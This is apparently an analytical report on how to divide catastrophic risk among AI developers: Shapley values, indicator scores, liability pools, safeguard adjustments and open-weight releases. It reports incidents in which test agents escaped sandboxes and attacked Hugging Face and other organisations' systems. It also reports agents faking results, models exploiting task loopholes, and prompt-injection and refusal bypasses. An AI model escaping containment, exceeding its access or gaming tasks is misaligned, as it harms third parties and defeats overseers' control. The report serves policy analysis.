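Developer A has a positive Shapley value even though its existence makes the world safer. In a third of the orders, A arrives first, when there are no other developers, and adds 40 points of risk. A could object that a world without other developers isn't a real option. That objection wouldn't matter to an insurer, which pays out whenever A's system causes the disaster, and 16.5 points is the right basis for A's premium.

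If A's system had a 90 per cent chance of being safe, even its Shapley value would be negative (−13.2 points), and a common pool would have to pay A to stay in business. Scaringi and Bianchetti (2025), in *Sharpening Shapley Allocation*, say negative shares are valid in theory but can be a problem in practice, and propose adjustments that remove them without changing the total.

### CoVaR and the indicator score

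*Value at risk* is a loss that a bank or a financial system will exceed only with a small probability, such as 1 per cent. *CoVaR* (Adrian and Brunnermeier, 2008) defines a bank's ΔCoVaR as the system's value at risk when that bank is in distress minus the system's value at risk when the bank is in its median state. Two banks that look equally risky on their own can have very different ΔCoVaRs, because trouble at one tends to coincide with trouble across the system more than trouble at the other does.

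The New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2011), describes ΔCoVaR as a marginal contribution "in a noncausal sense". A high figure may mean that a bank harms other banks, or only that it suffers when they do. The banks' figures also don't add up to the system's total risk. Bernardi, Maruotti and Petrella (2018), in *Multivariate Markov-Switching models and tail risk interdependence*, fixed this second problem by applying the Shapley value to a version of CoVaR for five large US banks. They found that each bank's contribution, and even the ranking of the banks, changed dramatically during periods of financial instability.

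The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, uses a much simpler method to identify globally important banks. It scores each bank on its size, its links to other financial firms, how hard its services would be to replace, its complexity and its cross-border activity. Each category counts for 20 per cent of the score, which depends on the bank's share of the total for a group of large banks. Banks with higher scores must hold more capital.

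| Method | What it needs for banks | What it would need for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | Size, chance of default, loss on default and common exposures | The risk posed by every possible group of developers |
| ΔCoVaR | A long record of market prices that includes crises | A record of catastrophes or close substitutes |
| Indicator score | Figures that banks report each year | Reported compute, users, agents and so on |

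Only the indicator score is close to practical for AI. We can build one for the original A, B and C by averaging their shares of four measures: training compute (50, 40 and 10 per cent), users (20, 70 and 10), users who run agents with action tools (50, 23 and 27), and unweighted holder-weeks (39, 34 and 27). With equal weights, the scores are 40 per cent for A, 42 for B and 18 for C.

These scores add up to 100 per cent because the shares on each measure do. They also depend on a choice of weights that nobody can check against the outcome. B leads A by 47 per cent to 36 if users count twice as much as each of the other measures, but A leads B by 46 to 32 if users don't count at all. A composite score is less sensitive to one bad proxy than a single measure is, but an average of four proxies for risk still doesn't measure the risk itself. The score also doesn't reflect whether one developer's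 model could replace another's.

### The nearest work on AI

No published study seems to have used the Shapley value, or any other rule of this kind, to divide catastrophic risk among AI developers, and the closest work divides up something else.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack for the non-profit SaferAI. In each model, the expected yearly damage is the product of four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success and the damage per attack. The paper uses Shapley values to divide the change in risk due to AI among these factors. Because the factors multiply, it divides the change in the logarithm of the risk. If AI doubled the number of attackers and made success four times as likely, the risk would be eight times as high, and one third of the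 increase would be assigned to the number of attackers and two thirds to the chance of success.

None of the four factors was the largest contributor in all nine models, and the number of attempts per attacker was not the largest in any of them. Most of the estimates came from language models simulating experts, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The Shapley value was practical for them because they had an explicit formula for the risk, so they could calculate it for every combination of factors, including combinations that had never occurred, but there is no agreed formula for how the risks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind combine.

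*CENTRY* splits one system's risk between datasets, hardware and models. It calls this split an "operational" allocation and does not claim that the parts are causally independent. When risk comes from an interaction between parts, the user's calibration of the ratings determines which part it is assigned to. Developers' shares could work the same way, as an agreed convention for budgeting, if everyone remembered that they were a convention.

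*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) comes closer to dividing risk among separate actors. It uses Shapley values to trace an extreme event in a system of several AI agents to each agent's actions, and measures risk against a safe baseline. A similar baseline for companies would be the risk if a developer behaved safely, instead of the risk if it didn't exist. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) divides liability for losses that spread through a network, using weights that coincide with a Shapley value. It assigns no liability to those who only suffer losses.

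These formulas may also be wrong to assign the whole risk to developers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who gave primary responsibility for most risks both to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They gave comparatively little to the companies that provide the infrastructure. The survey doesn't divide responsibility among individual developers. But if governments share responsibility, a formula that divides 100 per cent of the risk among developers assigns them some of the risk that comes from governments' failures.

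### Shared residual liability

A legal proposal comes closer to billing each developer. Under Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), a company that caused a catastrophe would pay what it could, and the other frontier companies would together cover the rest. Friedman models this on the state funds that pay an insurer's customers when the insurer fails. The proposal aims both to compensate victims and to give companies a reason to watch each other, since each would owe money for its rivals' disasters.

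Each company's portion would be proportional to its "riskiness". Friedman suggests approximating this with a formula based on the company's compute, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI products, much as the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation combines several measures to decide what banks pay. He doesn't specify the weights. The formula is a composite score and doesn't estimate how much risk each company adds.

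Suppose A causes $300 billion of damage and can pay $100 billion, leaving $200 billion for B and C. Their bills depend on the formula:

| Basis for the bills | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | $160 billion | $40 billion |
| Revenue | $187 billion | $13 billion |
| Average of compute and revenue shares | $175 billion | $25 billion |
| Shapley values from the 10–5–1 example | $167 billion | $33 billion |

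Friedman wants safer companies to owe less, but his formula seems to work against this aim because none of its three inputs rewards better safeguards. A company could cut its bill by earning less, without becoming any safer. The formula would also need some measure of safety practices.

The incentive to watch rivals is less affected by errors in the formula, because B has reason to worry about A whether B would owe $160 billion or $187 billion. C has much less reason to worry if it expects to owe only $13 billion. The scheme also starts only after a court has found one company liable, so it doesn't settle who is responsible when an attacker has used two companies' models.

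Companies might take more risks if their rivals will pay for the damage. Friedman answers that the rivals could pay only after the responsible company had run out of money, or could lend it the money instead of giving it. He adds that the public already bears the cost when a company can't pay. This is a fair reply, but the surviving developers might be no more able than the responsible company to cover a loss as large as the $16 trillion that, by an estimate he cites, Covid-19 cost the United States.

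### Worlds that never existed

Calculating the Shapley value for three developers requires the risk in seven worlds: one with all three developers, three with two of them and three with only one. Only the first is the world we live in. With ten developers, the calculation requires the risk in 1,023 worlds. Leave-one-out uses only 11 of those, which are our own world and ten close to it that each lack one developer.

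Scaringi and Bianchetti judge the Shapley value the best compromise among the common ways to divide financial risk, and they find that random sampling keeps the computation manageable even with tens of business units. Their risk models can calculate a loss for any group of units, so a bank can work out its risk without a particular trading desk. The obstacle to doing the same for AI developers is that nobody can observe how the past ten years would have gone without, for example, Google DeepMind.

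Guesses about these other worlds can change the shares a lot. In the 10–5–1 example, C alone would pose a 1 per cent risk. But if A and B had never existed, C might have hired their researchers and attracted their investors, and posed a 5 per cent risk. Changing that one number raises C's Shapley value from 0.93 to 2.26 points, and lowers A's from 9.70 to 9.03 and B's from 4.73 to 4.06. The real world is the same in both cases, so no evidence from it could directly settle which shares are right.

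Tarashev and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a bank's own losses don't depend on which other banks exist. They acknowledge that this assumption would fail if they treated the banks as a network that passes on shocks. The assumption is even harder to accept for AI developers, who copy each other's methods and compete for the same staff. In their 2009 article, they suggest sorting institutions into a few bands instead of relying too heavily on exact figures. That would suit AI as well, since a regulator might be able to defend a rating of "high, medium or low" but not a figure of 9.70 points.

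To measure participation, an analyst has to estimate only how likely a catastrophe is in the actual world and whose system it would come through. That is still very hard, and if a disaster needs two developers' systems, the analyst also has to decide how to divide it between them.

### Splitting and merging

A developer's Shapley value can depend on how many companies it consists of. In the earlier case where A, B and C all succeed or all fail, any one of them is enough to create the whole 72 points of risk, so each is assigned a third. If A splits into two companies that both run its system, four companies are in identical positions and each is assigned a quarter. The split raises A's combined share from a third to a half, although the total risk is unchanged.

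*Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves a general version of this for people who sell data to train models. When each newcomer adds less to a larger group, a seller who copies its data and poses as two sellers never loses under the Shapley value, and may gain. The effect is small when there is little overlap:

| Case | A's share as one company | A's combined share as two |
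|---|---|---|
| Independent chances of 10, 5 and 1 per cent | 63% | 64% |
| Independent chances of 80 per cent each | 33% | 46% |
| All succeed or all fail | 33% | 50% |

A data seller wants a larger share because it is paid according to its share, but an AI developer would be charged according to its share and so has an incentive to merge. If B and C merged in the last case, their combined share would fall from two thirds to a half, and A's would rise from a third to a half although A had done nothing. A could also save money by persuading the regulator to count B's subsidiaries as separate developers. Treating companies under common ownership as one, as banking law already does, would stop the crudest versions of this, but not a real merger.

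For banks, by contrast, Tarashev, Tsatsaronis and Borio (2016) prove in *Risk Attribution Using the Shapley Value* that a bank's share grows faster than its size, other things equal. In one of their earlier examples, banks about five times as large as the others had shares roughly 18 times as large. A bank that split into parts that could fail separately would therefore tend to lower its combined share. If the parts always failed together, the split shouldn't change the combined share. CoVaR has this property, according to lecture slides from Princeton University, because a bank's CoVaR equals the sum of the CoVaRs of the identical clones it splits into.

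Simple proxies mostly avoid the problem. If A divided its chips and customers between two companies, together they would still have 50 per cent of the compute and 20 per cent of the users. Holder-weeks are an exception, because two companies with A's dangerous ability would count for 104 weeks a year instead of 52, and their combined share would be 57 per cent instead of A's original 39.

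## Adjusting a developer's share for its safety practices

Neither the composite score nor Friedman's billing formula rewards better safeguards. To correct this, an analyst could estimate how much danger each developer's models would create without safeguards, then subtract the amount its safeguards prevent.

### Why precautions should count

Two developers with equally capable models can pose very different risks. One might filter requests for help with weapons, watch its agents closely and test new models in sealed environments, while the other does none of this. If both had the same share, the careful developer would pay for its precautions and also for the risk they had already prevented, and the careless one would have no reason to improve. A developer controls its own precautions, but not how many would-be attackers exist or how quickly its rivals advance.

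Tests show large differences in how models behave. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, measures how often models cheat by exploiting loopholes in a task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan also hid malicious instructions in content that the models had to process. Within 15 attempts, these attacks compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time and an open-weight Nvidia model 94.3 per cent of the time.

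The models aren't equally capable, so some of the gap may reflect ability more than attention to safety. Google also has the best result on one test and a very poor result on the other, though the tests used different Google models, so a single safety score for a company can hide large differences in its results.

### The residual-risk formula

*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after safeguards have done their work:

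residual risk = exposure × hazard × fraction that safeguards fail to stop

*Exposure* is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as the number of users or agents. *Hazard* is how dangerous each unit of exposure would be without safeguards, so it rises as models become more capable.

Suppose a large developer has an exposure of 70, a small one has 30, and the hazard is the same for both. The large developer's safeguards stop 90 per cent of its risk, leaving 7 units, while the small developer's safeguards stop 50 per cent, leaving 15. The small developer therefore carries 15 of the 22 remaining units, or 68 per cent of the remaining risk. If it matched the large developer's safeguards, its remaining risk would fall to 3 units and its share to 30 per cent.

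The formula also applies to developers A, B and C. In the table, the hazard before safeguards is the earlier figure for how dangerous each developer's users are (3, 1 and 2). The safeguards stop 95, 90 and 50 per cent of that danger, respectively.

| Developer | Exposure | Hazard | Not stopped | Residual risk | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 3 | 5% | 3 | 15% |
| B | 70 | 1 | 10% | 7 | 35% |
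| C | 10 | 2 | 50% | 10 | 50% |

Without the safeguards, the shares would be 40, 47 and 13 per cent, as before. C goes from the smallest share to the largest.

Anthropic's August risk report similarly breaks down the risk from misaligned models into the probability of a problem, the expected harm if it occurs and the fraction of that harm left unmitigated. thezvi accepts this as an accounting identity, "if you could measure these things".

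The fraction that safeguards fail to stop is especially hard to measure, because it depends on how persistent attackers are. If the large developer's safeguards stop 90 per cent of attempts, and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 15 times has a 79 per cent chance of getting through. The same attacker is almost certain to get past the small developer's safeguards. The small developer's share of the risk from such attackers is then only 35 per cent, close to its share of exposure. Real attempts probably aren't independent, but Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

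### Two ratings of safety practice

Nobody publishes the fraction of catastrophic risk that each developer's safeguards stop. The nearest substitutes are ratings of companies' policies and practices.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which Stelling, Murray and colleagues wrote for SaferAI in 2025, scores 12 companies' written safety policies against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. A firm commitment scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing policy on every criterion would score 54 per cent.

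The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers conduct as well as policy. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and "existential safety", which concerns the control of very advanced AI. Five companies appear in both studies:

| Company | Written policy | Index score (0 to 4.3) | Index grade | Existential safety |
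|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 21% | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| xAI | 16% | 0.65 | F | F |

The index also gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral an F.

These scores can't go straight into the residual-risk formula. They may put companies in roughly the right order, but they don't show how far apart the companies are. No evidence supports treating either score as the share of danger that a company's safeguards stop, and the two scores would give different results. With the policy score, Anthropic would fail to stop 66 per cent of the danger and xAI 84 per cent, so xAI would be about 1.3 times as risky for the same exposure and hazard. With the index score, taken as a fraction of the maximum 4.3, xAI would be about 2.2 times as risky.

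### Does a written policy predict lower risk?

A detailed safety policy may make a developer safer, because staff know before a crisis what to do and outsiders can notice when the company breaks its commitments. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have the two highest-scoring policies, also took the top seven places in Gray Swan's test for cheating. But they may have done well because they have more money and staff, not because of their policies.

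Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they checked only whether a policy contained a commitment, and could not tell whether the company kept it or whether the process behind it was any good. A company could promise outside audits and then hire a weak auditor. xAI promised to share test results but released Grok 4 without a *model card*, the document in which developers usually report them. Conversely, a company with good private practices but a short policy would score too low.

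Developers can also change their policies just when those policies start to matter. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds. It calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". This is a good reason to prefer evidence of what companies do, some of which became available in 2026.

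### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. Agents running on the two models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, about a week after the attack peaked.

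OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. A month earlier, an OpenAI team had seen agents using the internet without permission. OpenAI also found that its training may have accidentally rewarded similar behaviour.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three of its models broke into the real systems of three organisations, starting in April. The tests used an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open. Anthropic says that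 either company could have caught the problem sooner, and that it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing before release, as Axios notes.

These incidents are weak evidence about the safeguards on public products, because OpenAI and Anthropic both ran their tests without the usual safeguards. Anthropic says its public safeguards would have blocked the attacks. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, replied in a letter to the company that no outsider can check this while it withholds the logs. The incidents are better evidence of how well each company contains and monitors its own models. An analyst would need to calculate residual risk separately for public and internal use and add the two.

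### Why incident counts mislead

If we count the Hugging Face attack as one incident, OpenAI has one incident and Anthropic has three, so Anthropic's share of the two companies' total is 75 per cent. If we instead count the agents or test runs that took part, OpenAI has about 700 and Anthropic has six, so Anthropic's share is less than 1 per cent.

A rate would be fairer than a count, because a company that runs more tests has more chances to find problems. Anthropic found its six among 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But Casar complains that Anthropic hasn't fully explained which period, models and types of test those runs cover. A comparison would also need equivalent figures from OpenAI and Meta.

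The count also depends on how hard a company looks. Anthropic knew of no such incidents on 22 July and had identified three by 24 July, although its past conduct was the same on both dates. The earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months. Neither of the two victims Anthropic reached had detected the activity.

Suppose a careful developer runs more tests than a careless one, searches the results more thoroughly and publishes everything it finds:

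| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Break-outs per 10,000 runs | 1 | 5 |
| Actual break-outs | 10 | 10 |
| Break-outs it finds | 8 | 2 |
| Break-outs it discloses | 8 | 1 |

The careful developer accounts for eight of the nine public incidents, or 89 per cent, although its models break out at one fifth of the careless developer's rate. If a regulator set shares by public incidents, the easiest way for a company to cut its share would be to stop looking for incidents.

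Companies differ greatly in how much they disclose. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports on an academic index that scores companies out of 100 for what they publish about their main models. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic also publishes cases of people misusing its models (2026), so it may look worse than a company that doesn't disclose misuse of its own.

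Public databases have the same problem. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, gives the date 1 September for events that took place between April and July. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. METR wants companies to track such cases systematically, The Decoder reports. Until they do, the number of incidents a developer reports is a poor estimate of the number it has had.

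### Eleven months without a filter

Anthropic's biological-weapons filters show how far safeguards in practice can differ from stated ones. The company first deployed models with these filters in May 2025, the month of the policy version that Stelling and colleagues scored highest. From then until April 2026, the filters didn't run on the contractor platforms that Anthropic overlooked in its February report. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the filters and the logs that would have recorded dangerous requests.

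Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors had no screening that could stop even a moderately skilled attacker from getting a job. When Anthropic discovered the gap, it used another model to check every message that people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, but all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The gap therefore seems to have done little or no harm, but Anthropic learned this only afterwards.

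In the residual-risk formula, a gap in a filter's coverage matters more when the filter is good. Suppose a filter stops 99 per cent of dangerous requests but doesn't cover 5 per cent of a developer's exposure. The developer then misses 5.95 per cent of the danger, about six times the 1 per cent it would report from testing the filter. If the filter stopped only 50 per cent, the same gap would raise the missed share from 50 to 52.5 per cent. Attackers who knew about the gap would make both figures worse.

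Neither rating could have reflected this gap. Stelling and colleagues scored only the written policy, and the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, more than two months before Anthropic disclosed the gap. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had found a different weakness in the company's February report, concluding that it didn't adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research. Outside reviewers can catch some errors of this kind, but only in the systems they know to examine.

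A correct estimate of how much a safeguard stops can go out of date when the developer changes the safeguard. After releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic retrained its biology filter to block far fewer harmless requests. The company checked that the new version still generally caught harmful ones, but any estimate of how much the old filter stopped would need to be tested again on the new one.

### When the safest-rated developer is also the most capable

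A developer can have the best safeguards and still pose the most risk if its models are the most dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI lead both safety ratings, but they also make some of the most capable models. thezvi's *AI #195* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's capabilities index in November 2026. Under the rough conversion of index scores above, Anthropic would pose more residual risk than xAI if its exposure times hazard were more than about 2.2 times xAI's. That is quite possible if a few dangerous abilities account for most of the hazard.

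Defenders of adjusting for safety can reply that the formula already allows for this, because it counts hazard separately. Suppose a leader and a follower have equal exposure, but the leader's models are ten times as hazardous. The leader's safeguards stop 90 per cent of the danger, and the follower's stop 50 per cent. The leader then has 1 unit of residual risk and the follower has 0.5, so the leader's share is 67 per cent. If the follower's models catch up but its safeguards don't improve, its residual risk rises to 5 units and the leader's share falls to 17 per cent. A lead in capability may last only weeks or months, so the follower's poor safeguards could soon matter more.

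This reply is a valid objection to a measure that uses safety ratings alone. But it assumes that safeguards stop the same fraction of the danger however capable the model is, and the Hugging Face attack is a reason to doubt that. OpenAI's agents escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, which a weaker model might not have found. If the leader's next model were twice as hazardous and its safeguards stopped 80 per cent of the danger instead of 90, its residual risk would quadruple. An analyst would have to measure the safeguards again for each new model, and the low grades for existential safety suggest that even the best-rated companies may not have adequate safeguards for the most capable models.

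## Who carries the risk from released weights, distilled models and published methods

A developer can retest and repair a model's safeguards only while it controls the model. It gives up that control when it releases the weights, and it has no control over a new model that a rival trains on its model's answers or builds with its published methods. When a model built from the developer's weights, answers or methods is dangerous, several companies have contributed to the danger.

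One view is that the original developer carries all the risk, because nobody can undo a release. Another is that the risk passes to whoever modifies or deploys the model, because they make the last decision before any harm. A compromise is to divide the risk between them. The answer may be different for distilled models, because a developer chooses to release weights and publish methods but often tries hard to prevent distillation.

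### Why a release points back to the originator

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the hacking abilities of AI models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, explains that a developer that releases a model's weights can no longer monitor or ban users, improve the safeguards on copies, or withdraw the model. The developer can still train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can often easily reverse that training.

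Some open-weight models hardly need modifying before an attacker can use them. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, helped government testers with offensive hacking without objecting. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, also helped to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison. If an attacker can use a model as released, there is no modifier to share responsibility for the harm with the originator.

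The case for assigning the risk to downstream users is that most users of open weights do nothing dangerous with them. AISI notes that companies can run open models privately and adapt them, and that some safety research needs access to the weights. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities, calls this overstated because a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. The Hugging Face case is a good reason to subtract some benefit from the original developer's share of the risk, but Hugging Face is an AI company, and a hospital would probably have done worse.

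### The marginal-risk framework of 2024

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, tried to settle such arguments by asking how much an open release adds to the risk of misuse. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises their method in six steps:

1. Specify the threat.
2. Analyse the risk that exists without open models.
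3. Analyse the existing defences.
4. Present evidence of the marginal risk of releasing the weights.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues found that research at the time couldn't establish the marginal risk for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that people disagreed partly because they had studied different steps under different assumptions.

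There is now more evidence, at least on hacking. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but hadn't yet reached users. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the model turned the fixes into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. This bears on the fourth step, though answering it fully would also require knowing how well an attacker could do with closed models or none. It also suggests an answer to the fifth, since browser makers could shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it.

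The framework has the same problem with rising baselines as any comparison with competitors. It also doesn't determine C's share of the risk. Even if everyone agreed that C's release added 0.3 percentage points of risk, someone would still have to decide how much of that to attribute to C and how much to the people who modified and deployed its model.

### How far open models trail

The lag between closed and open models shows how soon a dangerous ability becomes available without a developer's controls. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) estimated this lag by matching each open model to the earliest closed model that scored at least as well on the Artificial Analysis index. AISI estimated it using 70 short hacking tasks and a set of longer simulated attacks.

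| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General | 3.4 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The figures don't show a steady trend. AISI measured a narrowing gap, but Epoch's later estimate for a newer model is near the top of AISI's range, and the two organisations use different tests. All of the general estimates may also be too low. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured lag of four months would really be nearly eight.

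An open model can also be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable than the best one. In yaroslavvb's data, GLM-5.2 scored 51 and matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was significantly worse at hacking than the newest closed models. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

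AISI's longer tests also show how an open model can lower an attacker's costs. One simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open model GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier. Each run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.5.

C's share depends more on how well A's and B's safeguards work than on how long after A's model C releases its own. If those safeguards stop every attacker, C's release accounts for all the risk of misuse from the moment it comes out, whether that is four months after A's model or ten. If attackers can already get past them, C adds much less.

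### How much permanence adds

Suppose C's released weights create 0.1 percentage points of risk in their first year, and a closed model creates the same amount but its developer retires it after two years. If the annual risk stays constant, the open model adds 1 point over ten years and the closed one adds 0.2. If the annual risk halves each year because defences improve, the open model adds about 0.2 points and the closed one 0.15.

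The permanence of a release therefore matters most when the danger lasts. Once users have installed a fix for a software flaw, an old model's information about the flaw is of little use. Instructions for making a pathogen could remain dangerous for much longer. So the originator has a much better case for handing over its hacking risk after a few years than its biological risk.

### What the distillation disputes establish

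Someone can distill a model without access to its weights by sending it many questions and training their own model on the answers. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of doing it to Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
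|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and tool use by agents |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, programming and computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning and grading answers |

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would make good training data for a reasoning model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns with high confidence through internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other companies.

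This accusation comes from a competitor, Anthropic, which describes the records behind it without publishing them. Anthropic also uses the accusation to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins, which matters because Anthropic calls distillation legitimate in other settings. Fake accounts would break Anthropic's terms of service either way, but that doesn't show how much risk the copying added.

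The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much distillation improved a rival's models. DeepSeek accounts for only about 1 per cent of the total, and nobody outside the company knows how much its models improved as a result. Anthropic says its rivals' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but it doesn't estimate how good the rivals' models would have been otherwise, which is needed to calculate a developer's share of the risk.

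Suppose C's distilled model poses 0.4 points of risk, and the model C could have built without A's answers would have posed 0.2. The Shapley value assigns C the 0.2 points it would have created anyway and splits the other 0.2 equally, so A's share is 0.1 points and C's is 0.3. A's share would be zero if C could have built an equally dangerous model alone, and 0.2, the same as C's, if C could have built nothing dangerous alone.

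### Does copying without consent move the share?

This calculation gives the same result whether A sold its answers to C or C took them through fake accounts, because A's consent affects who is to blame but not what made C's model dangerous.

There are still good reasons to assign more of the risk to C, the copier. C decided to build the model and can add safeguards to it, whereas A can do neither. If A's share included the risk from copies it tried to prevent, that share could rise while A's own conduct improved.

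Anthropic adds that illicit copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Kimi K3's willingness to help with hacking fits this claim, since its developer, Moonshot, is one of the companies Anthropic accused of copying. But GLM-5.2 helped too, and Anthropic didn't accuse its developer, Z.ai. Weak safeguards may therefore depend more on what a developer chooses to do after training than on whether it copied. If so, a copier is also responsible for its model's weak safeguards, because it could have chosen differently.

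Distillation may also pass on dangerous abilities less completely than useful ones. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 trails so far behind at writing exploits. A developer that distills another's model can learn only from the answers it gets, so a model that refuses to write exploits gives it little to learn from. If so, A's safeguards also reduce the risk from C's copy, and A deserves credit for that reduction.

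Assigning all the risk to C would go too far if A had carelessly ignored obvious signs of copying. A could then keep part of the risk, like a nuclear operator with inadequate security. Adequate controls would be hard to define, because even a careful developer might miss some copying. Anthropic describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. A reasonable rule would assign all the added risk to the copier unless the original developer's controls fell below a stated standard.

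### What a published method changes

A published method can reach every rival at once, but it is harder to trace than weights. The spread of reasoning models gives some idea of how fast this happens. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 followed four months later. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model. By comparison, an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4. Epoch AI describes R1 as a rival to o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

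OpenAI didn't publish the recipe for o1, so the four months between its release and that of DeepSeek's model don't measure the effect of publishing a method. The release dates also don't show how much OpenAI's launch affected DeepSeek's timing. It may have made a large difference, if DeepSeek needed only the proof that such a model was possible, or hardly any, if DeepSeek was already working on the same idea.

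DeepSeek published its method along with R1's weights, and the effects of the two releases are hard to separate. A company that later built a reasoning model might have used the method, trained on R1's answers, modified the weights or done none of these.

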